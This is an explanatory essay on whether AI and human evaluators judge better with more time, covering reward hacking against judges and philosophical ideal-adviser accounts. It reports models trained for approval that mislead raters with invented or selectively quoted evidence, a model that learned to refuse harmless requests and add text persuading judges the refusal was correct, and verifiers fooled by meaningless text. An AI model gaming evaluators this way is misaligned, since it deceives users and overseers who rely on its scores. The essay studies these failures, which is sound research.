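| The judgement resists words | Direct verdicts stay ahead after all these changes, and the written reasons keep appealing to simple rules | Use direct verdicts based on many labelled examples |

Suppose a judge gets 80% of verdicts right when it answers directly and 74% when it reasons first. If averaging the reasoned scores over five runs raises accuracy to 79%, most of the loss came from reasoning that hid the judge's uncertainty. If accuracy stays at 74%, the five runs probably share the same mistake. The developer might then delete an irrelevant paragraph from every input. If the reasoned verdicts rose to 79% accuracy while the direct ones stayed at 80%, that would suggest the paragraph had distracted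 the judge as it reasoned.

Some errors have more than one possible explanation. In *OSWorld-Pro*, some judges called more subgoals feasible the longer they reasoned. They may have been defending an early guess or thinking of increasingly unlikely ways to reach the goal. Asking them to argue against feasibility first would help distinguish these explanations. If a judge then called many more subgoals infeasible, whether or not they were, it would be defending whichever side it started on. If it corrected its mistakes but kept its correct verdicts, it had probably been missing evidence it could recognise.

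With small changes, the same tests work on human raters. A company can have one group score outputs before explaining their reasons in writing and another group score them afterwards, then compare both sets of scores with an answer key. If the scores given first are more accurate, the company should record each score before the rater starts writing. Raters can still write their reasons, which help others check their work.

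## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the evaluator

Training on an evaluator's verdicts changes the model and so affects every answer it writes afterwards, unlike best-of-n selection, which leaves the model unchanged. In a common method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, the evaluator scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Because the scores are the only information about quality used in training, a wrong answer that the evaluator scores highly becomes more likely, just as a right one does.

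### How training multiplies an evaluator's errors

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, 49% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong but convincing. The evaluator accepts 90% of the right answers, 10% of the ordinary wrong ones and all the convincing wrong ones, so 89% of its verdicts are correct. Suppose also that each round of training makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often the evaluator accepts it.

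| Round of training | Right | Wrong, ordinary | Wrong, convincing | Accepted by the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 51% |
| 5 | 97% | Almost 0% | 3% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 0% | 14% | 91% |
| 40 | 42% | 0% | 58% | 96% |
| 60 | 8% | 0% | 92% | 99% |

Training works very well at first. But by round 5, nearly all the remaining wrong answers are convincing, so the false-acceptance rate has climbed from 12% to almost 100%. Convincing wrong answers then replace correct ones, because the evaluator accepts them slightly more often. The overall acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that rate sees steady progress.

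An evaluator that accepted 12% of every kind of wrong answer would also judge 89% of the original answers correctly, but it would never cause this collapse, because no kind of wrong answer would have an advantage over right ones. Measuring accuracy on ordinary outputs therefore cannot distinguish these two evaluators.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the harm from a faulty verifier depends less on how often it errs than on whether the model can find an error and repeat it. In one of those studies, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, still reached 72% on a standard test, against 76% with correct rewards. In another, researchers made the verifier reward any answer that contained a particular word. The trained model got 0.6% of its answers right, against 85.6% with a sound verifier. When a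 similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

A judge's accuracy is still some guide to whether training against it will help. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which judges with at most 81% accuracy left a model worse than before training, while judges with at least 92% improved it. Models also differ in how well they tolerate random errors, and another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% of its rewards were reversed.

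### Human raters after training for approval

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model for approval makes it better at misleading people. They distinguished three rewards: correctness according to an answer key, ratings from people with limited time, and a training proxy, which is an automatic substitute for human ratings. Developers need the proxy because training requires far more ratings than people can provide. The model learns only from the proxy, so if the proxy has the same weaknesses as human raters, a model that exploits them may mislead people too.

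For questions about the long QuALITY stories, Wen and colleagues used two proxies for human evaluators. One was a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on answers and supporting arguments. The other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming problems, the proxy rewarded a program for passing the problem's two simplest tests. This was a reasonable imitation of human raters, who in a pilot had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The proxy's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.59, close to the correlation between two people's ratings (0.63).

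The reading task had 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and the programming task had 10 students with Python experience. The researchers had started with 45 and 20, but dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. Readers had three minutes per answer. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Each rater saw a question only once and didn't know whether the answer came from the model before or after training.

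| Set-up | Rise in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | False acceptances, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, proxy for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general proxy | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. With the proxy made for the reading task, raters did worse than chance after the model was trained.

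Reduced effort doesn't explain the rise in errors. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained, so the rise wasn't due to a few gullible people.

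The raters' written reasons suggest how the outputs misled them. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent and used convincing-looking evidence that was invented or selectively quoted. The wrong programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on tests, and the programs often passed all the raters' tests. In one example, the model's program passed 58% of the full test set before training and 27% after, but only the pre-training program failed a rater's first test.

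Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models got more answers right, and their false-acceptance rates rose much less. The raters worked under the same time limits, so time pressure alone cannot explain the large rises in the main experiment, and the choice of reward also mattered.

The study doesn't show whether giving raters more time would have prevented the problem, because it never varied the time limits. With an hour, a reader could have looked up each quotation and found the invented ones, but a programmer might have written 20 more simple tests and missed the same error. The raters' time limits also didn't affect training directly, because the rewards came from the proxies and the raters' verdicts were used only to measure the result. The reading-task proxy was based on verdicts from people who had no time limit.

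### A disputed reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to reproduce the reading result and found serious problems with the training set-up, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The published code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. They asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the originals, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward models were given none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

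Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general proxy, giving both the model and the reward model the full story. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the model's stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy remained close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the full stories.

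In a reply printed with another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original authors defend withholding the story from the reading task's reward model. They say this imitates real supervision, because people with limited time cannot check a long article for every answer. On this view, the reward model resembles a rater with no time to read. But a real rater with three minutes can look up at least one quotation, so with such a rater the model in the experiment would have risked a penalty for inventing one.

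The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training for human approval produces such large effects. It doesn't overturn the measurements of human error, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters. They also did not retrain on the programming task, although they found that the code truncated about a third of its problem descriptions. They accept that training for approval can reward a model for misleading people, but dispute how much it does so in a realistic set-up.

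The corrected experiment suggests that a better-informed evaluator can make honesty the easier way to earn a reward. But both the model and the evaluator had the story this time, so the model could now find the right answer, which may explain most of the improvement.

### Training against direct and reasoning judges

AI judges allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can train the same model against judges that reason for different lengths of time. Liu, Yu and colleagues did this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) for general chatbot requests, where no program can check the reply. Their standard was a larger reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b at high effort, which scored about 164,000 replies from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those scores.

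The researchers trained the direct judges to predict only the standard's scores. They trained most of the reasoning judges to imitate the standard's written reasoning as well, and then used reinforcement learning, with larger rewards for scores closer to the standard's. They used each judge to train small chat models for up to 1,200 steps. The standard then scored the trained models' replies to 1,000 new requests.

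All the judges gave very high scores to the models trained against them, but the standard's scores were very different. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement between the judge and the standard on ordinary replies.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the standard | Standard's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Direct, 14 billion, with a checklist from the standard | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
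| Reasoning, 8 billion, never shown the standard's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, taught the standard's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, taught the standard's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

How closely a judge agreed with the standard on ordinary replies poorly predicted the results of training against it. The direct judge with a checklist agreed most closely, but models still learned to exploit it. The small reasoning judge in the fourth row agreed less than either direct judge, but the models trained against it scored far higher.

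Liu and colleagues also varied how long the judge reasoned by having 8-billion-parameter judges imitate the standard at three effort settings. The judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 reasoning tokens, and their agreement with the standard rose from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3. Models trained against the 43-token judge earned its top scores sooner and then did worst under the standard. Models trained against the 200-token judge did better, and those trained against the 982-token judge did best. By these scores alone, longer reasoning seems to prevent the failure.

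The researchers read more than 100 replies from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In all of them, the model refused a harmless request and added text designed to persuade a judge that refusing was correct. It had learned to influence the evaluator used as the standard as well as the judge it trained against. Its scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, which suggests that it had discovered an effective trick.

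The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each model's replies with a baseline model's. The Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind o3 at 92.4%. These are all old models now, but a model with only 8 billion parameters would still not be expected to score among the leaders. On the benchmark's harder technical requests, the Llama model scored only 39.1%. A second Llama model, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of replies, used a related trick and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical requests.

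The high scores therefore reflected an ability to mislead judges more than better quality. A person who asked for an essay and received a refusal would probably see the problem within seconds. The judge used as the standard had far more computation, but it could still reason its way to approving the refusal by treating the reply's false claims as facts. It still missed this trick after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn against it.

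In the comparison between effort settings, "better" means a higher score from gpt-oss-120b, and the highest scores came at least partly from misleading it. A judge that imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also have the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on the judge works on gpt-oss-120b too. That would explain why reasoning judges that had never seen gpt-oss-120b's reasoning led to an ordinary collapse. The tricks that worked on those judges did not work on gpt-oss-120b, so its scores exposed the failure.

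### Judges that test well and train badly

More reasoning by the judge doesn't always produce a better model, even according to the evaluator used as the standard. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing models against Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test than the direct judges, which gave verdicts without reasoning first. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained against direct judges reached a higher peak score from a 32-billion-parameter evaluator. Earlier versions of some reasoning judges also trained better models than later, more accurate versions did.

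This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' ranking, and differences in how the judges were trained may partly explain the conflict. Raychev and colleagues trained the reasoning judges with reinforcement learning and the direct ones on labelled examples, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. In Liu and colleagues' study, reasoning judges helped only if they had been trained to imitate the standard's reasoning. Both studies also measured success with another AI evaluator. When Raychev and colleagues tried a different evaluator on a smaller scale, the results were inconclusive.

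Mathematics allows a firmer check because a verifier can compare a model's final answer with a known one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined a simple matching program with an AI verifier that reviewed the answers the program rejected. Training a small reasoning verifier for this job raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62% and made its acceptances more reliable. But after about 450 rounds of training a model against this verifier, the model's rewards suddenly rose while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model had learned to submit meaningless text that the verifier accepted.

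A direct verifier with 3 billion parameters did not have this problem, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that a reasoning verifier is easier to manipulate because the submitted answer can influence the text it writes before its verdict. The two verifiers also differed in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The original version of the small reasoning verifier caused no trouble in training either, although meaningless symbols fooled it 24% of the time in a separate test. The researchers think the model in training was too weak to discover that flaw, which a stronger model might have found.

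*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured how quickly models find a direct judge's errors. Small Qwen2.5 models solved grade-school maths problems, and a larger model judged whether each solution was correct without seeing the right answer. At the start, each judge's acceptance threshold passed 80% of right answers. The table shows the results for the smallest model, which initially solved 33% of a separate set of problems.

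| Size of the judge | False acceptances at the start | False acceptances, steps 101–150 | Steps until the rise reached 30% of its possible maximum | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 14 | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 17 | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 49 | 33% |

The model's wrong solutions became fluent and plausible. A slightly larger model wrote one in which every step was correct except the final sum, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. Rewarding right answers directly raised that larger model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, while using the judges' verdicts as the reward gave no clear gain. For the smallest model, even rewarding right answers directly made no detectable difference in such a short run, so the 7-billion-parameter judge may not be the reason that model failed to improve when trained with it.

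The strongest judge delayed the failure and made it less severe, at least for the 150 steps in the table, but its false-acceptance rate still roughly tripled. Judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families differed widely in how far the model could exploit them, so size alone did not protect a judge. None of these judges reasoned before answering, so the results show the value of a more capable judge but not whether reasoning helps.

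### Removing the failure or delaying it

If longer deliberation catches most convincing wrong answers but not all of them, the rest can still take over during training. In the invented example at the start of this section, convincing wrong answers made up 1% of the original answers and overtook the right ones after about 37 rounds. Suppose a slower evaluator catches most of them, so that only 1 answer in 10,000 is still wrong and certain to pass. Those answers overtake the right ones after about 81 rounds, so making them a hundred times rarer only slightly more than doubles the time they take.

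Suppose instead that the slower evaluator accepts each convincing wrong answer only 80% of the time, while still accepting 90% of right answers. Convincing wrong answers then become less common relative to right ones in every round, and the collapse doesn't happen. The evaluator still accepts many wrong answers, but the model no longer gains by producing them instead of right ones. Training favors wrong answers only if the model can produce one that the evaluator accepts more often than a right one.

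The evidence on AI judges mostly suggests that better judges delay failure without preventing it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, larger direct judges only postponed the collapse. Reasoning judges seemed to prevent it, but the replies themselves showed that they had not. The failure also became harder to detect, because the outputs scored well on both the standard and a popular benchmark. With a direct judge, the developer would have seen a gap between the judge's scores and the standard's.

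Extra effort is most likely to remove a trick when it gives the evaluator evidence that exposes it. Looking up quotations can catch invented ones, and running more varied tests makes it harder for a faulty program to pass. Reasoning for longer about the reply alone offers less protection, since the reply may contain the claims that mislead the judge. Even an accurate judge can only apply the criteria it has. Gupta and Joshi describe training on medical questions in which a strong judge applied a checklist without becoming less reliable over time. Judges without the checklist still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts, because the checklist had missed part of what makes an answer good.

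Adding an occasional careful verdict to many quick ones may not be enough either. In the experiments with verifiers that rewarded a particular word or phrase, Gupta and Joshi replaced some of the faulty verdicts with correct ones. Doing this at every tenth step helped with the milder failures, but preventing a complete collapse required it at every second step. Even then, the model kept using the rewarded text.

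It is still unknown whether giving human raters more time removes the failure or only delays it. These experiments can't settle the question because none of them trained one model on three-minute verdicts and another on thirty-minute verdicts, continued long enough for a late failure to appear, and then checked both models against an answer key.

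## Tasks with no answer key

Such an experiment needs an answer key, and for many AI outputs nobody can make one. No independent record shows which of two stories is better, or whether a chatbot was wise to advise someone to leave her job. A developer has to decide what counts as a better verdict on such outputs before asking whether more time leads to one.

One proposal defines the right verdict as the one the evaluator would reach with more time and information. By this definition, a rater's quick choice between two stories is wrong if she would choose the other story after thinking for long enough. An answer key can be used to check whether the extra thinking corrected a mistake, but this proposal counts the quick choice as a mistake whenever the later verdict differs.

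### The ideal adviser

Philosophers developed this idea as an account of what is good for a person. Loeb (1995) quotes Peter Railton's version, in which a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he had full and vivid information about himself and his situation and reasoned without mistakes. The informed self acts as an adviser to the uninformed one. For example, if a person is lost, his informed self wouldn't need a map but would want him to look for one.

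In *Facts and Values* (2003), Railton explains that the value in question is the kind people argue about when they ask which lives are good to lead. He holds that natural facts determine it, regardless of anyone's opinion. If so, even advice has an answer key in principle, although nobody can look it up. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) argues that the account can hardly do everything it is meant to do.

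Rosati (1995) calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts. They assume that one informed self can compare all the lives a person might lead. Murphy (1999) notes that the accounts differ over how much that self must know. Railton requires full information, while the philosopher Richard Brandt requires only established facts. But more information doesn't always make someone a better judge. A rater who has studied a mystery for an hour knows far more about it than a first-time reader, but the ending can no longer surprise her. If the story's quality depends partly on that surprise, she has lost some of the experience she needs to judge it.

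Rosati's own objection concerns authority. According to Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, reports that Rosati also claims these accounts identify a person with their current motivations, although the person may have ideals that conflict with them. For instance, someone who is easily flattered may want to change that. Beaulieu replies that such ideals are part of a person's motivations, so the informed self can take them into account. But this doesn't settle which should take priority when an ideal and a desire conflict.

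### Long reflection as a standard for AI

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied a similar idea to AI. In a 2012 proposal, he imagined giving a person almost unlimited time and computing power, inside a simulated world, to work out what she values. His later essays on approval-directed agents describe a more practical system, which takes the action its user would rate highest after considering it at length. The user can't do this for every action, so the system has to predict her ratings. A developer could collect carefully considered ratings for a small sample of actions and train the system to predict the rest.

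In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) explains the appeal of defining value by what an idealised version of a person would want, but argues that this can't provide a single authoritative standard. One difficulty is that "full information" would require a mind far larger than a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, who recommends filling the world with intricate machines that bounce light around. The present Carlsmith would prefer happy puppies, and the larger mind can't explain to him why choosing them would be a terrible mistake. It may have discovered something precious, or its values may have drifted until they have little to do with his.

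Someone also has to choose how the idealised person will reflect. Carlsmith considers three ways to make this choice. The first is to let the facts decide, but facts alone don't determine how much weight to give simple principles against particular intuitions. The second is to rely on the person's present views about how to reflect, but those may conflict or be mistaken. The third is to ask which method she would choose after ideal reflection, but this is circular because it assumes that we already know what ideal reflection is.

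Such deliberation also has no natural stopping point. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think for longer and check their work. A more modest approach is to improve a person's judgement in small steps, with each improved version choosing the next. This avoids handing the decision straight to a mind we can't understand, but each version still needs a view of what counts as an improvement.

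### When a longer verdict has authority

A verdict reached with more time can serve as the standard for a quick one only if the evaluator's verdicts settle as she takes longer. If she prefers one reply after an hour, the other after two and the first again after three, there is no final verdict for her quick choice to match, and the one-hour verdict can't be the standard just because the experiment ended then.

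Raters who start with different opinions, or hear the arguments in a different order, also have to reach the same verdict. Suppose the argument for reply A has strength 3, the argument for reply B has strength 4, and a rater gives half weight to any argument against her current view. If she hears the argument for A first, A wins 3 to 2, but if she hears the argument for B first, B wins 4 to 1.5. She may never change her mind after either verdict, so a settled verdict isn't necessarily right.

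The reason for changing a verdict matters too. Noticing a misread sentence is a good reason, while wanting to finish the job is a bad one. Persuasion is harder to classify. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Afterwards they think it showed them a better way to live, while an altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing.

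He suggests that persuasion is more suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. A developer could test for this by giving one group of raters a skilful argument for reply A and another group an equally skilful one for reply B. If each group ends up favouring the reply it heard defended, the arguments have changed minds without showing which reply is better. The test would miss misleading arguments that work only because of their particular content. It could also flag harmless influences, since people come to love their home towns in much the same way wherever they grow up, and that doesn't seem like a mistake. Persuasion is a greater concern when a model is trained on verdicts reached after more time because, by Goodhart's law, the model may learn arguments that work best on people who spend an hour with them.

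### A preference that changes twice

In an invented case, a man asks a chatbot whether to lend his brother money. A rater compares two replies and gives a verdict after 1, 10 and 60 minutes. She scores each reply on its kindness and on how well it fits the brothers' situation.

| Time | Fit, A and B | Kindness, A and B | Weight on fit | Total, A and B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8 and 7 | 8 and 5 | 70% | 8.0 and 6.4 | A |
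| 10 minutes | 4 and 7 | 8 and 5 | 70% | 5.2 and 6.4 | B |
| 60 minutes | 4 and 7 | 8 and 5 | 40% | 6.4 and 5.8 | A |

The rater noticed between the first minute and the tenth that reply A assumes the brother has a steady income, although the man's question says his brother has lost his job. Anyone can check this by rereading the question. If fit matters as much as she originally thought, her ten-minute verdict is better than her one-minute verdict.

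Her second change of mind came without new facts. She gave the replies the same scores but now cares more about kindness, and the scores don't show why. She may have realised that a cold reply would make the man ignore even sensible advice. She may also have grown tired of thinking about money, or found the warmer reply more appealing each time she reread it.

The one-minute and sixty-minute verdicts agree, but for different reasons. The first rested on a mistake about the brother's job and the last on a different view of what matters, so their agreement doesn't show that the quick verdict was right. The three verdicts also don't show that her preference has settled, since a rater who chose at random each time would change her mind at both later points in one case out of four.

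More evidence could help show which explanation is right. The rater could judge the replies again the next day, when she is rested. Other raters could read B first, or learn about the brother's job at the start. The sixty-minute verdict would have more support if most of them came to favour kindness for the same reason and kept that view, and much less if their preferences depended on which reply they read first.

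### Seeing the same differences and choosing different winners

Real judges also disagree about what matters, as Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeProfile*. They asked 21 AI judges to choose between two replies in 50,013 pairs, and separately to pick which reply had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity or detail. They repeated the quality comparisons with the replies in the opposite order and kept only consistent answers. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the quality comparisons. This figure excludes two judges that were strongly swayed by the order.

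Nineteen judges compared two replies suggesting home workouts and split 11 to 8 over which was better. All 19 found reply B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight found reply A more insightful, so their disagreement had little to do with either quality.

Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each quality mattered to each judge. For each judge, they fitted a formula that predicts its choices:

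chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …))

Each d records which reply has more of a quality, each w is the weight of that quality, and b is a general leaning towards one side. Suppose d is 1 when A has more of a quality and −1 when B does, and b is zero. A judge with a weight of 1.5 on insight and 1 on specificity would choose the more insightful workout reply over the more specific one 62% of the time, or 38% of the time if the weights were reversed.

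The fitted weights differed between judges but stayed much the same when the researchers fitted them to different halves of one judge's data. The weights describe a judge's choices, not necessarily the process behind those choices. They also can't explain every disagreement. When two judges could be compared on at least 20 qualities and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

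Judges disagreed about the replies themselves more often on some of the qualities that mattered most. When judges chose different winners, they agreed only 66% of the time about which reply had the more correct final answer, and 64% about which was more factually accurate. More checking could settle some of those disputes, but it is less likely to settle how to weigh a correct but tedious reply against a livelier one.

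Changing only the weights given to what the judges noticed raised their average agreement with reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0% on new pairs of replies. But different sets of labels required different weights. The people or models that labelled one dataset tended to prefer wordier replies, while those that labelled another tended to prefer shorter ones. A judge can't work out which standard its employer wants by thinking longer about a single pair of replies.

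Cao and colleagues also asked seven people to judge 21 pairs on which the AI judges had disagreed. The people agreed with each other on 57.6% of the overall choices and 92.8% of the comparisons of qualities. The set was small and deliberately selected, but the results show that judges can observe the same qualities and still prioritize them differently. Because the study didn't vary how long the people or the AI judges could think, it can't show whether more time changes a judge's observations or its priorities.

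### Stories without an agreed winner

*JudgeProfile* found that AI judges disagreed with each other, but those in a study of short stories agreed far more than the human readers did. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by models trained to reason at length with stories by models without that training. Seven English and psychology students read 60 pairs of stories, each about 500 words long. They chose the reasoning model's story in 55.2% of votes. An AI judge preferred it in 59 of the 60 pairs, or 98.3%.

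"Reasoning" here describes the models that wrote the stories, so these figures don't show what happens when a judge reasons for longer. The judge combined five set-ups, which differed in the model, the number of scored examples in the prompt, and whether the model reasoned in writing before giving a score. None varied the length of that reasoning. The researchers raised the reasoning effort of one story-writing model, GPT-5, from about 7,800 tokens to 11,600. Readers' preference for its stories over GPT-4o's rose from 60.0% to 62.9%, a difference too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

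One comparison tested the effect of the judge's own reasoning by running Llama 3.1 70B with and without written reasoning, using the same number of scored examples each time. Across five qualities, including empathy and engagement, the judge favoured the reasoning models' stories 90.2% of the time without written reasoning and 77.7% with it, counting ties as half. The readers favoured them 58.0% of the time, so reasoning brought the judge closer to the readers' preferences. But on an older set of stories, reasoning slightly lowered the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, from 0.578 to 0.561.

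The judge's 98.3% is also a share of pairs, while the readers' 55.2% is a share of votes, so the two can't be compared directly. If four of the seven readers had preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, it would have received 57% of the votes, but a judge that always agreed with the majority would have chosen it every time. The stories from the DeepSeek models are clearer evidence against the judge. Readers gave the reasoning model only 42.9% of their votes on these stories, but the judge preferred it in 19 of 20 pairs and agreed with most readers in only 30% of them.

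But the readers' majority is a weak standard. Two readers chose the same story only 51.9% of the time, barely more than chance. All seven agreed on three pairs, and coin tosses would produce about one unanimous pair in 60. The researchers argue that the readers had different priorities, since most readers' overall choices followed at least one of the qualities they had rated. One reader might consistently favour engaging stories and another authentic ones.

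More time might have led the readers to agree more, but we can't tell from this study. They worked at their own pace, with median times from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The fastest was a professional reader, and removing that person's votes barely changed the results. Three of the seven reported fatigue. One thought it would have changed their choices, and the other two said it might have. If longer sessions had changed the readers' verdicts, the researchers would have needed to rule out fatigue before treating the later verdicts as better.

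### Reference labels made by deliberation

Where answer keys exist, people often had to deliberate to make them. Wilson and Schooler used expert ratings of jam as their standard, and Pang and colleagues used the answers of unhurried readers. The labels in *OSReward*, the test of judges that assess computer-using agents, are a more detailed example.

Sun and colleagues employed six computer science graduate students to label records of agents' work. The students first used the software themselves and had to write down their reasons for each verdict. Three students independently judged each of 1,128 records, and all three agreed on 75%. Two senior reviewers examined the other 282 together and reached a joint decision on each instead of counting votes. The reviewers removed 109 records with quality problems, which left 1,019. Between 17% and 28% of the final labels come from the reviewers' joint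 decisions, depending on how many of the removed records were among the 282.

A further review of 373 difficult records corrected 18 labels. The whole process took about 800 hours of work. A judge's "accuracy" on the disputed records is therefore its agreement with people who had more time, more experience and a chance to discuss the case.

We have good reason to trust the longer verdicts here because they concern what happened on a computer. If one reviewer notices that the agent never saved a file, the other can look for the file. The 18 corrections show that even carefully made labels contained mistakes, and another review might have found more, but the reviewers had evidence they could use to tell which verdict was wrong.

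Even these labels depend partly on what people choose to count as success. Sun and colleagues decided that an agent fails if it gives a correct answer without finding or confirming it on the computer. Someone who cares only about whether the answer is right might call the same work a success. A reviewer could study the record for a week and still not know which rule to use.

### Better or only different

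Reviewers of stories have no saved file to look for, but they can still find mistakes. Carlsmith gives the example of a man who wants his puppy to be happy, not knowing it is a simple robot with no feelings. When he finds out, he no longer cares about its happiness in the same way. Nobody has to give him a new standard, because his original concern was for an animal that could feel.

Inconsistent judgments can also reveal a mistake when there is no answer key. Carlsmith describes a woman who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and who pays to exchange each travel ticket for one to the city she prefers. If each exchange costs $10, after three exchanges she has her original ticket and $30 less. Similarly, a rater who prefers story A to story B, B to C, and C to A has reason to think again, whatever makes a story good.

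When a rater compares stories, a verdict she reaches after more thought can pass checks that a quick one fails. It may fit the text better, stay the same when the stories appear in the opposite order, or remove a circular preference, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. She can also compare her reasons for both verdicts and say what she missed the first time. These changes improve her verdict by standards she already accepts.

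However, conflicting verdicts can pass the same consistency checks. Suppose a rater prefers story A to B, B to C, and C to A. She can make her preferences consistent by reversing any one of them, and her choice of which to reverse determines whether A, B or C wins. An hour of thought may make her consistent without giving her a reason to choose one story over the other two.

Her later approval doesn't settle the matter either. Carlsmith points out that a process that changes a person's values can easily make her approve of the process too. If the test were whether people endorsed their new views, the readers of the egoist novel would pass. An AI judge that defended its first impression at length might also write that its reasoning had improved the verdict.

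A fairer test is to tell the rater who judged quickly only the fact that the longer deliberation uncovered, and let her reconsider at once. In the loan example, she would learn that the brother has lost his job. If she then chooses B, the ten-minute verdict is a correction by her own standards. If a later change convinces only people who have spent the full hour with the replies, it may reflect an insight that takes an hour to reach, but there is little basis for calling it a correction.

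Raters who deliberate for longer may not all choose the same winner, but what they do agree on can still be useful. Carlsmith thinks his possible idealised selves might want very different things, but hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks. Similarly, careful raters might split evenly between two sensible replies about the loan, while almost all of them reject a third that tells the man to steal the money. A developer could use that rejection as a reference label and record the choice between the other two as disputed.
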